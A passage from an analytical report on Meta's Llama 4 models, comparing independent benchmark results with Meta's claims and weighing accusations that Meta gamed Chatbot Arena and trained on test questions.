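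Digits, an accounting software company, saw a similar gain on its own benchmark. Its *Significant Performance Improvements in Llama-4-Scout with Latest vLLM Updates* reports that Scout's accuracy rose from 46.4 to 51.9 percent after the updates, while the average wait fell from 4.89 to 1.98 seconds. Scout had trailed the older Llama 3.3 but moved ahead of it. The rate of invented answers rose slightly, from 0.46 to 0.58 percent.

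Artificial Analysis raised Scout's index from 36 to 43 and Maverick's from 49 to 50 within days, although the models had not changed. The scores rose because it began accepting multiple-choice answers phrased as "The best answer is A", which it had previously rejected. Meta had used that wording in its MMLU tests of Llama 3, according to Unsloth, so Llama 4 may have picked up the habit in training.

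The best evidence that correctly installed models performed as Meta said comes from vLLM's developers, who ran Maverick through MMLU Pro on three kinds of chip and got 80.2 to 80.4 percent, against Meta's 80.5. So Al-Dahle was right that poor installations explained some of the bad results, and independent scores on exam questions rose to about the level Meta had claimed. But Scout made most of the documented gains. Maverick's index score changed by only one point and stayed below DeepSeek V3's, so hosting faults can't explain why Meta's better model failed to lead.

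### Programming

Programming was Llama 4's clearest failure. Epoch AI's *Aider Polyglot* describes the polyglot benchmark, a public test from the open-source coding assistant Aider. The test uses 225 of the hardest exercises from a programming education site, in six languages. The model edits the code files, and the testers run automatic checks. If the code fails, they show the model the results and give it one more attempt.

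Maverick solved 16 percent, or about 36 exercises. Meta had claimed coding results comparable to DeepSeek V3's, but the previous December Willison had reported that an early version of DeepSeek V3 solved 48.4 percent, about three times as many. *Llama 4 smells bad*, FastML's critical review for developers, said Maverick's score was close to that of Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B, an older Chinese open-weight model with less than a tenth of Maverick's parameters.

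Maverick did much better on LiveCodeBench, where the model writes a new solution to each standalone problem. *Llama 4 Maverick on LiveCodeBench*, by LayerLens, a company that sells model evaluations, reports a score of 45.4 percent, slightly above Meta's own figure of 43.4, and ranks Maverick 22nd of 43 models. This is compatible with its weaker result, since a model can write short programs well and still be poor at changing existing files or using error reports to fix its work. Coding assistants depend on editing and fixing code, so developers who tried Maverick in their usual tools would have seen its weakest performance.

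It is unclear whether faulty hosting also lowered Maverick's Aider score. Epoch AI, which copies the leaderboard, still lists 16 percent, but perhaps nobody repeated the test. The documented corrections added about three to six points on other tests, while Maverick trailed DeepSeek V3 by 32 points on Aider.

### Mathematics and science

Epoch AI also lists results for other models. The table compares Maverick with Meta's previous flagship and two closed models released within five weeks of Llama 4. Scores are percentages.

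| Test | Maverick | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Medium 3 | GPT-4.1 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH Level 5 (hard school competition problems) | 73 | 50 | 82 | 87 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 67 | 51 | 60 | 66 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (very hard expert questions) | 6 | not listed | 5 | not listed |
| ARC-AGI-1 (visual puzzles with an unstated rule) | 4 | not listed | not listed | 4 |

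Of these subjects, Maverick was strongest in science, where it matched GPT-4.1 mini and beat Mistral's model by seven points. Epoch AI measured a science score for Maverick within three points of Meta's, and a 16-point gain over Llama 3.1 where Meta had reported 21. Maverick improved on Llama 3.1 even more in mathematics, but both new rivals were well ahead of it.

GPT-4.1 mini and Mistral Medium 3 beat Maverick at mathematics by 14 and 9 points, though neither is a reasoning model, which writes out long workings before it answers. Defenders of Llama 4 could fairly object to comparisons with o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, both of which Patel cited to Zuckerberg, because o4-mini is a reasoning model and Gemini 2.5 Flash can work as one.

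Some people who tried Maverick thought it had more ability than it showed. One reader of Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter found it "oddly smart" in places, blamed the post-training, and suspected the base model might be good. The science scores fit that guess, though the reader had not been able to run the base model to check.

### Long documents

Scout's 10-million-token context was the only feature in which Llama 4's published specifications beat every rival's. But a context limit is only the amount of text a model will accept. It doesn't show whether the model can find what matters in that text or connect one part with another.

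Meta used the usual kind of retrieval test for long contexts, in which the question normally repeats words from the hidden sentence. If the text includes "The best thing to do in San Francisco is eat a sandwich" and the question is about the best thing to do in San Francisco, the model can succeed by matching words.

*NOLIMA* (2025), a benchmark with code from Adobe Research, removed that shortcut by using pairs in which the question and the hidden sentence share almost no words. In one pair, the hidden sentence is that a character lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question is which character has been to Dresden. Answering requires knowing that the opera house is in Dresden and inferring that someone who lives beside it has been to the city.

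They then measured how performance declines as the surrounding text grows. Each model gets a base score on short texts, and its "effective length" is the longest text at which it keeps at least 85 percent of that score. For example, a model that answers 90 percent of questions correctly on short texts has to get at least 76.5 percent right on longer ones. The paper came out two months before Llama 4, and the researchers later added Meta's models.

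| Model | Claimed context, in tokens | Effective length, in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 128,000 | 8,000 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 1 million | 4,000 |
| Maverick | 1 million | 2,000 |
| Scout | 10 million | 1,000 |

Scout's effective length was 1,000 tokens, or about 750 words, which is a ten-thousandth of its claimed context. All four models did badly by this measure, and those with longer claimed contexts mostly had shorter effective lengths. Scout's result means that it had lost more than 15 percent of its short-text performance by the next length tested, not that it was useless beyond 1,000 tokens.

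Attention helps explain why indirect links are so much harder to find in long texts. A shared word gives the relevant token a large lead in the scoring, while a link through background knowledge probably gives it a smaller one. Suppose, for illustration, that the relevant token leads every other token by 8 points, which gives it e⁸, or about 2,981, times the weight of any other. Among 1,000 other tokens, it gets 2,981 / 3,981 of the total weight, or 75 percent. Among 256,000, it gets about 1 percent, while a token with a 12-point lead would still get 39 percent. Real models have many heads and layers that can compensate, but weaker links are still affected first as the text gets longer.

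A test with real stories gave a similar result. Fiction.live, a site for publishing and discussing fiction, built a benchmark of 36 questions about 30 of its stories. The testers cut each story to several lengths while keeping the details that matter, according to Epoch AI. To answer, a model must follow the order of events, keep track of what each character knows and infer things the author never states. The Decoder reported that at 120,000 tokens Gemini 2.5 Pro got 90.6 percent, Maverick 28.1 and Scout 15.6, which would fit 29, nine and five correct answers out of 32. Maverick was no better than Llama 3.3. The testers published these results within two days of the release, when many installations were faulty, so the exact scores are somewhat doubtful, but *NOLIMA* supports the same conclusion.

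Scout's best result was on code. *LongCodeBench* (Rando, Kyuragi and colleagues, 2025) gave models whole software repositories of up to a million tokens, followed by a multiple-choice question drawn from a real discussion among the software's users and developers. It excluded questions that GPT-4 could answer without seeing the code. In a separate task, the model had to fix a real bug, and a fix counted only if the software then passed all the relevant tests. The table gives the percentage of correct answers or successful fixes.

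| Model | Questions, 32,000 tokens | Questions, 512,000 tokens | Questions, 1 million tokens | Bug fixes, 32,000 tokens | Bug fixes, 1 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scout | 66.4 | 78.7 | 76.0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 72.6 | 78.7 | 80.0 | 1 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.2 | 68.1 | 69.8 | 23 | 7 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 66.4 | 70.2 | 65.5 | 10 | 2 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 61.9 | 70.2 | 40.0 | 0 | 0 |

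Scout tied for first place at 512,000 tokens and came second at a million, ahead of three Google models. The only other open-weight model that could take in a million tokens, Qwen2.5, was 36 points behind. This is the strongest evidence against the verdict that Llama 4 "wasn't amazing at anything". But it rests on only 47 questions at the first length and 50 at the second, so Scout's six-point lead over Gemini 2.5 Pro could easily be luck, while its much larger lead over Qwen2.5 probably isn't.

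Scout probably did so well here and so badly on the other two tests partly because a question about software usually names the function or class concerned, and the same name appears in the code. The model can find the right place by matching words, and having four answer options makes the rest easier. Fixing a bug offers much less help of this kind, and Scout fixed none of the 600 bugs at any length. The required answer format may have hurt some models, since GPT-4.1, a strong programmer, fixed only 1 or 2 percent. But at 32,000 tokens, GPT-4o fixed 11 percent and Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed 29 percent.

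In practice, nobody could buy the 10-million-token context. Willison found that the first hosts limited Scout to 128,000 or 328,000 tokens. Meta's own sample code put the limit at 1.4 million on a server with eight H100 chips.

### Images

Maverick's results with images were good, and closer to the top than its results in programming. Meta reported scores of 73.4 percent on MMMU, a set of college-level questions with pictures and diagrams, and 90 percent on ChartQA, which tests chart reading. Meta's launch post listed 71.7 and 88.3 percent for Gemini 2.0 Flash, and 69.1 and 85.7 percent for GPT-4o. vLLM's developers repeated the ChartQA test and got 89.3 to 89.4 percent for Maverick, so at least that score did not depend on a special setup at Meta.

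This doesn't clearly refute Bosworth, because Meta selected the rivals' scores in the comparison and the leads over Gemini 2.0 Flash were under two points. Meta also left out Qwen2.5-VL, an open-weight model from Alibaba that specialized in images and had come out in January. Alibaba had reported 96.4 percent for its largest version on a test of questions about scanned documents, where Maverick and Scout both got 94.4. Maverick was one of the best models of its time at reading images, and perhaps the best open-weight model that was also strong at text, but it was not far ahead of its rivals.

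### Price and speed

Zuckerberg told Patel that Scout and Maverick had "some of the highest intelligence per cost" of any model. The claim holds up as worded. Artificial Analysis found median prices of 24 cents per million input tokens and 77 cents per million output tokens for Maverick, and 15 and 40 cents for Scout. The Decoder noted that these were below even DeepSeek V3's prices and as little as a tenth of GPT-4o's. After the grading correction, Maverick and GPT-4o had the same score on the index, so a buyer who needed that level of general ability could save most of the cost by choosing Maverick.

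Llama 4 was not the cheapest model. With three input tokens for every output token, Maverick cost about 37 cents per million tokens and Scout 21. Meta's launch post listed Gemini 2.0 Flash at 17 cents on the same mix. But Google did not offer that model's weights, so a hospital or bank that wanted to keep its data on its own machines could download Maverick but not Gemini 2.0 Flash.

On a machine with enough memory, Scout was also fast. Willison relayed tests on an Apple M3 Ultra, a desktop chip with unusually large memory, where Scout at 4 bits per parameter took 61 GB and wrote about 47 tokens a second. To write one token, the computer has to read every active parameter from memory. The M3 Ultra reads roughly 819 GB per second, and a 4-bit Llama 3.3 has 35 GB of active parameters, so the older model could write at most 23 tokens a second. Scout was therefore at least twice as fast. Most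 hobbyists had graphics cards instead, and Willison quotes the AI researcher Jeremy Howard, who pointed out that a 4-bit Scout would not fit even on two of the best consumer cards then in common use.

The price advantage did not last. Maverick still cost 25 cents per million input tokens in 2026, but Artificial Analysis' *Análise de inteligência, desempenho e preço do Llama 4 Maverick* gives it 9 points on a much harder version of the index, below the median of 12 for comparable models, and rates it slower than average.

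### A generalist with open weights

Bosworth's verdict is right about programming, mathematics, and long texts that require inference. It is too strong if "amazing" means standing out among open-weight models on at least one task. Scout did so on questions about huge codebases, and in April 2025 no open rival quite matched Maverick's combination of text, images and low price. If "amazing" means beating every available model by a clear margin, no independent test shows Llama 4 doing that.

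Whether this is a failing depends on how people use the model. A company that runs its own servers may prefer one model that does everything acceptably, because each additional model takes up memory and staff time. For that company, Maverick's even record was an advantage. But a developer who downloads models for particular jobs has little reason to keep the second-best model for programming when the best one is also free and switching is easy.

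Such developers can still prefer a model that leads on no test if it is the best one that fits their hardware, which is why Lambert cared about the range of sizes. Willison recalled running two of the Llama 3.2 models on his phone and Llama 3.3 on his Mac, and he hoped for Llama 4 versions at about 3 billion and 22 to 24 billion parameters. Meta never released them. At the end of April 2025, Alibaba released its Qwen3 family in sizes that suited ordinary computers. Maverick, with 400 billion parameters, is tied on Epoch AI's composite score with Qwen3-8B, which has 8 billion. Qwen3-8B can reason at length before it answers, which probably inflates its score in this comparison. But it also fits on a single gaming card, and for many of the people who had made Llama popular, that would have been enough reason to choose it.

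## Whether the published scores described the released model

When outsiders repeated Meta's exam-question tests on a correctly installed Maverick, they got almost the same scores as Meta. Yet press accounts still describe Llama 4 as a case of manipulated benchmarks, and tend to merge three accusations: that Meta entered a version of Maverick tuned for conversation in Chatbot Arena and advertised its rating, that it used different models for different benchmarks, and that it trained its models on test questions. The evidence for these accusations is very uneven. Meta acknowledged the Arena entry from the start, in small print. The claim about different models rests mainly on one remark by a scientist who was leaving the company, and the claim about test questions on an anonymous post.

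### The Arena entry

LMArena runs Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks models by popular vote. A visitor types a request, reads answers from two unnamed models, and votes for the better one or declares a tie. Simply counting wins would flatter a model that had mostly met weak opponents. LMArena therefore uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method for rating players in sports and online games, as Singh, Nan and colleagues explain in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025). Each model gets a rating R, and on the usual scale the probability that voters prefer model A to model B is

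1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400)).

Two models with equal ratings should each win half the votes between them. A model rated 100 points higher than its opponent should win about 64 percent, and one rated 10 points higher only 51.4 percent. LMArena chooses the ratings that make the votes it has collected most probable, so a win against a strong opponent counts for more. Meta and much of the press call the result an ELO score, after the chess system that the Arena used at first. Because the votes record preferences, a model can raise its rating by being pleasant to read as well as by being right.

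Meta's launch post, *The Llama 4 herd*, credited Maverick with a "best-in-class performance to cost ratio" and, in the same sentence, reported an Arena score of 1417 for "an experimental chat version". That score put Maverick second, just below Gemini 2.5 Pro and above GPT-4o, according to The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025). Meta described the Arena version as "optimized for conversationality" in the small print of its launch material, and the entry was named Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental. Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* acknowledges that this label was correct, but points out that Meta left out that the result did not apply to the freely available model.

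A careful reader could therefore have learned that the Arena model was special, but not how much difference the tuning made. In the launch post, Meta also used the tuned model's rating to support a claim about value for money, although developers could neither download that model nor buy access to it. Willison, who had been impressed by the second place, told The Verge that he was kicking himself "for not reading the small print". He called the score "completely worthless to me" because he could not use the model that had earned it.

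Two days after the release, LMArena announced that it was publishing more than 2,000 of the disputed battles and adding the Hugging Face version of Maverick to the leaderboard. In the statement, preserved by Willison (2025), it wrote that "Meta should have made it clearer" that the experimental entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". The Decoder reported that the published battles showed consistently longer answers with more formatting and frequent emoticons. Ethan Mollick, a Wharton School professor who writes about AI, compared them with answers from the released model and wrote "They aren't close" in a post reproduced in Neowin's *Meta pushes back on Llama 4 benchmark cheating allegations*.

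By 11 April the released Maverick had its own entry on the leaderboard, in 32nd place. Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* notes that this was below GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, most of which had been out for some time. Patel put the ranking at 35th when he challenged Zuckerberg about it later that month.

In response, Meta spokesperson Ashley Gabriel told The Verge that "we experiment with all types of custom variants" and that the model on the Arena was a chat-optimised version that "also performs well on LMArena". Gabriel added that Meta had now released its open version and looked forward to seeing what developers made of it. Gabriel confirmed the facts but did not explain why Meta had advertised one model's score in its announcement of another.

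Whether this was cheating depends on what the word means. The Verge and Heise both found that LMArena's rules did not explicitly forbid custom versions, and Meta had labelled the entry as experimental. But the launch post was misleading, because anyone who chose the model based on it would have expected one ranked around second for conversation and got one ranked much lower. LMArena responded by tightening its policy, promising that the change would reinforce "fair, reproducible evaluations". Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident* attributes the confusion partly to users, many of whom had assumed that the experimental entry matched the public release, but that was a natural assumption about a score in a launch announcement.

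### Twenty-seven private variants

Meta had other unreleased models on the Arena besides the tuned Maverick. LMArena lets developers enter models under code names before release, collect votes on them, and then decide which to launch, without having to publish scores for the rest. Singh and colleagues studied how much developers used this arrangement, using records of about 2 million battles that covered 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025.

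*The Leaderboard Illusion* based its count of private models on about 5,800 battles collected for the paper between January and March 2025, and on the models' answers about their own identity. It counted 27 private variants from Meta, all in March, the month before Llama 4 came out. Google had 10 over the three months, and no academic laboratory had any. Adding the Arena's separate image leaderboard brought Meta's total to 43. The abstract of the paper's conference version keeps the figure of 27 but attributes it to "one provider". Models can be wrong about who made them, so the count isn't certain, but LMArena did not dispute it in its detailed rebuttal.

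Testing many variants and publishing the best score creates a bias even if all the variants are equally good. Suppose that 27 variants have exactly the same true rating. Each measured rating rests on a limited number of votes, so it misses the truth by a random amount, with a standard error of 10 points. Any single variant has only a 2.3 percent chance of coming out more than 20 points too high. The chance that at least one of the 27 does so is 1 − 0.9772²⁷, or about 46 percent. On average, the highest of the 27 scores is about two standard errors above the truth, so the best score overstates the model's strength by about 20 points. Under the same assumptions, the average overstatement grows with the number of variants, but more and more slowly:

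| Equally good variants tested | Average overstatement of the best score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points |
| 2 | 6 points |
| 10 | 15 points |
| 27 | 20 points |
| 50 | 22 points |

A standard error of 10 points is realistic. In March 2025 Singh and colleagues entered the same small model, Aya-Vision-8B, twice under different names without telling LMArena. The two copies scored 1069 and 1052, each with a margin of error of roughly 20 points, which corresponds to a standard error of about 10. Four other models ranked between them.

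LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* correctly objected that the two copies' margins of error overlap, so the difference between their scores is ordinary noise. But this doesn't answer the criticism. *The Leaderboard Illusion* argues that a developer who can see several noisy scores and publish only the highest turns harmless noise into a consistent advantage.

LMArena had a stronger case about the size of the advantage. In one passage, Singh and colleagues reported a simulated gain of about 50 points from testing 20 variants. In another, they reported about 100 points from testing 10. These figures cannot both be right for the same simulation. LMArena pointed out that the simulated gains depend on how widely the variants differ, which the researchers had chosen. It estimated the true effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes.

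That figure is compatible with the example above. The best of 50 scores is on average 2.25 standard errors too high, so 11 points implies a standard error of about 5 points for each variant instead of 10. The error shrinks with more votes. For evenly matched models, ignoring ties, it is about 350/√n points after n votes, or 10 points after 1,200 votes and 6 after 3,000. LMArena's practice had been to announce privately tested models once they had 2,000 votes. At that point the error is about 8 points, and the best of 27 equally strong variants would score about 16 points too high.

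LMArena also argued that the bias disappears as new votes come in, because votes cast after the choice don't have it. If a model has 2,000 votes from before the choice and 2,000 from after it, the overstatement falls by half. This protects people who consult the leaderboard months later, but it does much less for a score in a launch announcement, when the model has had little time to collect new votes. LMArena seems to have partly accepted this point, since it planned to mark a model's score as "provisional" until the model had 2,000 votes from after its release, if the developer had tested more than 10 models in parallel. The rule would have applied to Meta, which tested 27 variants.

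Luck of this kind still explains only a small part of Maverick's fall from second to 32nd. Nine models ranked between two differently trained versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, which scored 1097 and 1059. That result and the four models between the identical copies suggest roughly one model for every four points. If models were as closely spaced near the top, 30 places would span a little over 100 points. That is far more than the 16 or 20 points that selecting among equal variants could add, so most of the difference must have come from the tuning.

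The Aya-Vision-32B result also helps with the harder question of whether private testing is bad at all. The 38-point gap is too wide to be comfortably explained by noise, so voters probably did prefer one version. LMArena's view is that helping developers find their best model is good for everyone, which is a reasonable defence when the developer then releases the winner. It does not cover Llama 4, because Meta advertised the version that voters liked and released a different one. LMArena wrote that it had always published results only for publicly available models, but the experimental Maverick held second place while nobody outside Meta could obtain it.

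Willison found LMArena's first public reply disappointing because it did not address what he thought was the most interesting point in the paper, that developers could submit dozens of models, publish the best score and quietly withdraw the others.

Private entries also give developers data. A developer that runs its own model for the Arena sees every request visitors send to it, and Singh and colleagues raised their share of requests from 5.9 to 19.4 percent by entering three variants instead of one. When they increased Arena data from none to 70 percent of a model's fine-tuning examples, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from Arena questions, rose from 23.5 to 49.9 percent, with little benefit on other tasks. LMArena answered that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed questions and uses a language model as its judge, so the result does not show what human voters would do. The experiment still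 shows that a model can get much better at one style of test without improving much overall, which would fit the tuned Maverick. There is no evidence on whether Meta used Arena data to tune it.

No one outside Meta knows what the 27 variants were for, and Singh and colleagues could not see the variants' scores. Some may have been versions of Scout, and others may have tested changes unrelated to the leaderboard. The paper shows that Meta had an unusually large opportunity to choose a flattering score, but it does not show that Meta picked whichever of the 27 variants had the luckiest result.

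Both sides had a stake in the dispute. Most of the paper's authors worked at Cohere, which builds competing models, and they disclosed that they began the study after their own open-weight model seemed to appear in too few battles. LMArena, which was defending its main product, replied that any developer could test as many variants as its capacity allowed, that its policy had been public since March 2024, and that it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models since January 2025. But LMArena said it still had to add an explicit statement that every provider may test several variants, which makes it more plausible that smaller laboratories had not known they could.

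### "Fudged a little bit"

The claim that Meta used different models for different benchmarks became much better known in January 2026, when LeCun discussed Llama 4 with the Financial Times. Heikkilä, in *Computer scientist Yann LeCun*, quotes him as admitting that the "results were fudged a little bit". The rest of the sentence, which says the team used different models to get better results, is Heikkilä's paraphrase.

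Later versions lost that distinction. Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'* put the paraphrase in quotation marks, as LeCun's own words. Kahn (2026) went further in *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang*, writing for Fortune that Meta "later admitted" using unreleased versions, fine-tuned for specific tasks, to raise its scores in those areas. In its known statements, Meta admits only to using the chat version on the Arena. Perhaps Kahn was counting LeCun's remark as an admission by the company, but LeCun was about to leave Meta and was not speaking for it.

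The paraphrase is true in the narrow sense that Meta took its Arena score from one version of Maverick and its exam scores from another, and so used different models for different benchmarks. It could also mean that Meta used specialised models within its table of standard tests, perhaps one for programming and another for science. That would be much worse, because Meta did not label those scores "experimental".

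There is fairly good evidence against the broader reading for Maverick. Independent testers came within three points of Meta's figures on exam questions, chart reading, graduate-level science and short programming problems. If Meta had used a special model for any of these, the downloadable model should have done clearly worse. The evidence is less complete for Scout, which still scored about three points below Meta's figure on exam questions after engineers fixed a known software fault. Meta's translation tests with the Kalamang grammar book are harder to check, since Meta's Llama 4 page describes its long-context evaluations as internal runs.

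The same page gives the conditions for the other tests. Meta gave the models no worked examples and set them to choose the most probable token at each step, which removes most of the randomness from their answers. It did not use a majority vote over several answers. For programming and graduate-level science, where scores vary most, it averaged several runs. These conservative settings rule out some common ways of inflating a score, provided Meta followed them.

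In August 2026, the page listed no Arena score. The later paper *The Llama 4 Herd*, which collects Meta's specifications, also separates the 1417 figure from the standard tests and treats it as a marketing claim, as anyone judging the released models should.

LeCun was in some ways well placed to know what had happened, since he had founded Meta's research laboratory, had been its chief AI scientist for years, and was presumably talking to people who had worked on Llama 4. He was also admitting something embarrassing about an employer he had not yet left. But he did not lead the team that built the model. The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* cites his recent statement that he had had almost no involvement in Meta's language models since the first Llama, so his knowledge of the tests may have been second-hand.

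LeCun was also leaving after a dispute. In November, Smith (2025), in *The rise of Yann LeCun, the 65-year-old NYU professor*, relayed the news that he planned to leave and found a start-up. He told Heikkilä that staying had become politically difficult, and he regards language models as a dead end on the way to superintelligence. His new company is built on a rival approach, so he had some reason to be harsh about Llama 4. But "a little bit" is not especially harsh, and it fits what happened, since Meta's Arena score was misleading but most of its other scores were about right. His remark is better treated as support for what outsiders had established in April 2025 than as evidence of further manipulation.

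LeCun also said that Zuckerberg was very upset, "basically lost confidence in everyone who was involved in this" and then sidelined the whole generative AI organisation. It isn't clear whether "this" meant the handling of the scores or the whole failed release. In public, Zuckerberg was still defending the models at the end of April 2025, when he told Patel that optimising for public benchmarks had led Meta astray. That is hard to reconcile with the launch post from only weeks earlier, which advertised a score from a model tuned to please the voters on one of those benchmarks.

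### Training on test questions

The most damaging accusation is that Meta trained on test questions, because doing so may improve nothing but the score, while tuning a model to please voters at least makes it more pleasing. The accusation began with the anonymous forum post that Al-Dahle was replying to, which Neowin quotes in translation. According to the post, Meta's internal model was still far behind the best open models after repeated training, and the company's leaders then "suggested mixing various benchmark test sets into the post-training process" to get results that looked acceptable, with a deadline at the end of April. The writer claimed to have resigned and to have asked Meta to leave their name off the technical report.

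Al-Dahle denied that Meta had trained on test sets. No named employee has publicly supported the accusation since, and LeCun's reported comments were about which models Meta tested, not what it trained them on. The post's author wrote that leaders had suggested the practice, but did not say that engineers had carried it out or identify any of the tests. According to Neowin, the rumour was believable largely because people had already noticed that the Arena's Maverick behaved differently from the released one. But entering a tuned model in the Arena, where people vote for the answers they prefer, has no bearing on whether test questions were in the training data.

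The independent scores can't settle this accusation, because if Maverick had memorised the questions, it would score well no matter who ran the test. To check for memorisation, outsiders would need questions written after Meta had finished training, or reworded versions of old ones. A model that had memorised answers should do noticeably worse on these than on the originals, while a clean model should do about equally well on both.

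The closest available check on whether Meta trained on benchmark questions is LiveCodeBench, which has problems newer than Llama 4's pre-training data. Maverick's improvement there slightly favours Meta, as do some of its bad results. Maverick did poorly on Aider's public programming exercises and trailed GPT-4.1 mini on a well-known set of school competition problems. A company mixing benchmark questions into training would have had every reason to include both sets.

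Meta's own tables offer another rough check. If test questions had entered during post-training, as the post alleged, scores should have risen unusually sharply between the base model and the finished assistant. On MMLU Pro, a test of exam questions, Maverick's score rose from 62.9 to 80.5 percent, a gain of 17.6 points, and Scout's rose 16.1 points. The 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 gained 11.8 points, while Llama 3.3 scored 15.1 points above the Llama 3.1 base model of the same size. Llama 4's gains were therefore larger than those of the earlier models, but not far above Llama 3.3's. Meta tested base models and assistants under different conditions, and better post-training would also produce a larger gain, so this comparison could reveal only very heavy cheating.

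No public evidence contradicts or proves Al-Dahle's denial. Meta has not opened its post-training data to outsiders, and test questions can end up in training data by accident, because popular ones circulate widely on the internet and developers have to filter them out. Still, an anonymous accusation without supporting documents is weak grounds for concluding that Meta cheated deliberately.

### What Bosworth did not mention

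In his reported remarks at Davos, Bosworth criticised the model but did not mention how Meta had reported its scores. A model can lack a point of view and not be amazing at anything even if all its published scores are accurate. If by "point of view" he meant a recognisable character, the chatty, emoji-filled Maverick on the Arena arguably had one, but Meta released a different version. LeCun's interview had appeared earlier that month, so the subject was current. But conceding that Meta had advertised a score for a model nobody could download would have invited doubts about the benchmark figures it was about to publish for its new model.

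## Why Llama 4 fell short

Bosworth has given two explanations for Llama 4's failure, and Zuckerberg has given a third. Two former Meta researchers blame how the company treated research, and outside analysts blame particular engineering decisions. Most of these explanations are compatible, since a company that manages its research badly will probably make bad engineering decisions too. But Bosworth thinks Meta had run out of new ideas by the time it built Llama 4, while LeCun thinks it had plenty and didn't use them.

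### A model for nobody in particular

When Bosworth said at Davos that Llama 4 "didn't have a point of view", he most likely meant that nobody at Meta had decided what the model was for. His July 2026 interview with Kantrowitz makes this reading more plausible. Bosworth said there that the era of the "monolithic model" had ended around the launch of Llama 3. He meant the idea that a developer builds one model, tests how smart it is, and expects it to be that good at everything. He now wants a very capable, expensive model for the hardest tasks and cheaper models distilled from it for the rest. He also said Meta's focus was "100%" on helping consumers in their lives.

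Llama 4 already had roughly that structure, with Behemoth as the expensive model and Scout and Maverick as its cheaper students, but it lacked a definite user. The other possible meaning of "point of view", a recognisable character, looks slightly less likely given Zuckerberg's later comments. *扎克伯格谈Muse*, 龙's September 2026 report for Wallstreetcn, says that Zuckerberg has never believed an AI has one right personality, and that he wants people to set it themselves in Muse, Meta's personal agent app. He would hardly count the lack of a fixed character as a failing, though Bosworth may.

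If Meta hadn't chosen a particular user, one would expect Llama 4 to have features that suit different people and no clear lead anywhere. That is close to what Meta released, and the launch post was aimed at almost everyone. Defending the models in spring 2025, Zuckerberg told Patel that Meta judged them by what users valued. In a passage from the same interview quoted by Willison (2025), he said it had been "relatively easy" to tune a version of Maverick that ranked near the top of Chatbot Arena, but that the released version, "the pure model", had no such tuning. So Meta said it was guided by what people liked, but didn't release the version they had enjoyed talking to. Zuckerberg could reply that Arena voters are not typical users of Meta AI. Even so, the difference between the two versions suggests that Meta hadn't settled what it wanted.

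Something must also have gone wrong in how Meta built the models, because an undecided purpose doesn't explain Behemoth's problems or fully explain Maverick's weak programming. Behemoth had a clear job as the smaller models' teacher, yet Meta's engineers reportedly struggled to improve it. A model built to do everything should be middling at most things, but Maverick solved only a third as many of the Aider exercises as DeepSeek V3.

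### Changes that Meta had not tested properly

In July 2025, Patel and colleagues published the most detailed account of the engineering in SemiAnalysis, a post-mortem mostly about Behemoth. They blame chunked attention, a mid-training switch in expert routing, the training data, and the way Meta tested new designs.

Meta had been using public data such as Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. According to Patel and colleagues, it switched partway through Behemoth's training to pages gathered by its own new crawler. They consider a private crawler generally better, but say the team struggled to clean the new data and remove duplicates because it had never done this at such a scale. Duplicates matter because a page that appears 50 times has roughly 50 times the influence on training, and the model may memorise it. Patel and colleagues also say that Meta, unlike its leading rivals, did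 not train on YouTube videos and transcripts, which may have made it harder to build a model that handles more than text.

Their criticism of the testing is more general. No developer can afford to train a model of nearly two trillion parameters several times to see which design works best, so engineers run ablations, in which they train small models that are identical except for one feature and compare the results. An advantage at one size may disappear at a larger one, so they repeat the comparison at several sizes, which is known as a scaling ladder, and project the trend to larger models. In the invented example below, design A's error falls by a fifth with each tenfold increase in computing power, and design B's falls by a quarter.

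| Computing, relative to the smallest test | Error of design A | Error of design B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 110 |
| 10 | 80 | 83 |
| 100 | 64 | 62 |
| 1,000 | 51 | 46 |

Engineers who stopped after the first two tests and ignored the trend would choose A, and their full-sized model would be worse.

Patel and colleagues say that Meta put some architectural choices into the model without proper ablations and managed its scaling ladders poorly. They also say that Meta had competing research directions and no leader to choose between them. If they are right about the crawler, Llama 4 combined at least five large changes: mixture of experts, early fusion of text and images, attention in blocks, layers without position information, and a new source of web data. If nobody tested these changes separately, the engineers couldn't easily tell which one to remove when the model disappointed.

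Public evidence supports parts of this account. Engineers writing for PyTorch, an open-source toolkit for building AI models, say Scout and Maverick use token-choice routing, the ordinary kind. That is consistent with a switch during training, but equally consistent with Meta having used token-choice routing from the start. Patel and colleagues' claim that Meta lacked good tests for long texts is easier to believe, because Meta published so little evidence for Scout's 10-million-token context.

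The case against chunked attention is weaker for the released models. If the boundaries between blocks were the main problem, Scout and Maverick should have done well on short texts and badly on long ones. Both did badly on stories of 120,000 tokens, but Scout did well on questions about a million tokens of code. On *NOLIMA*, both declined noticeably within a few thousand tokens. A text that short crosses few boundaries, if any, so some other weakness must have contributed.

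The data claims are also hard to confirm. Maverick read charts and documents well, so a shortage of video evidently did not ruin its ability to understand images, although understanding video is a different skill. Patel and colleagues say Behemoth needed several times Llama 3's 15 trillion tokens, but Meta's own figure of more than 30 trillion is about double. Their broad claim that Meta changed too much at once with too little testing seems more secure than the specific causes they name.

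### Out of ideas, or unwilling to use them

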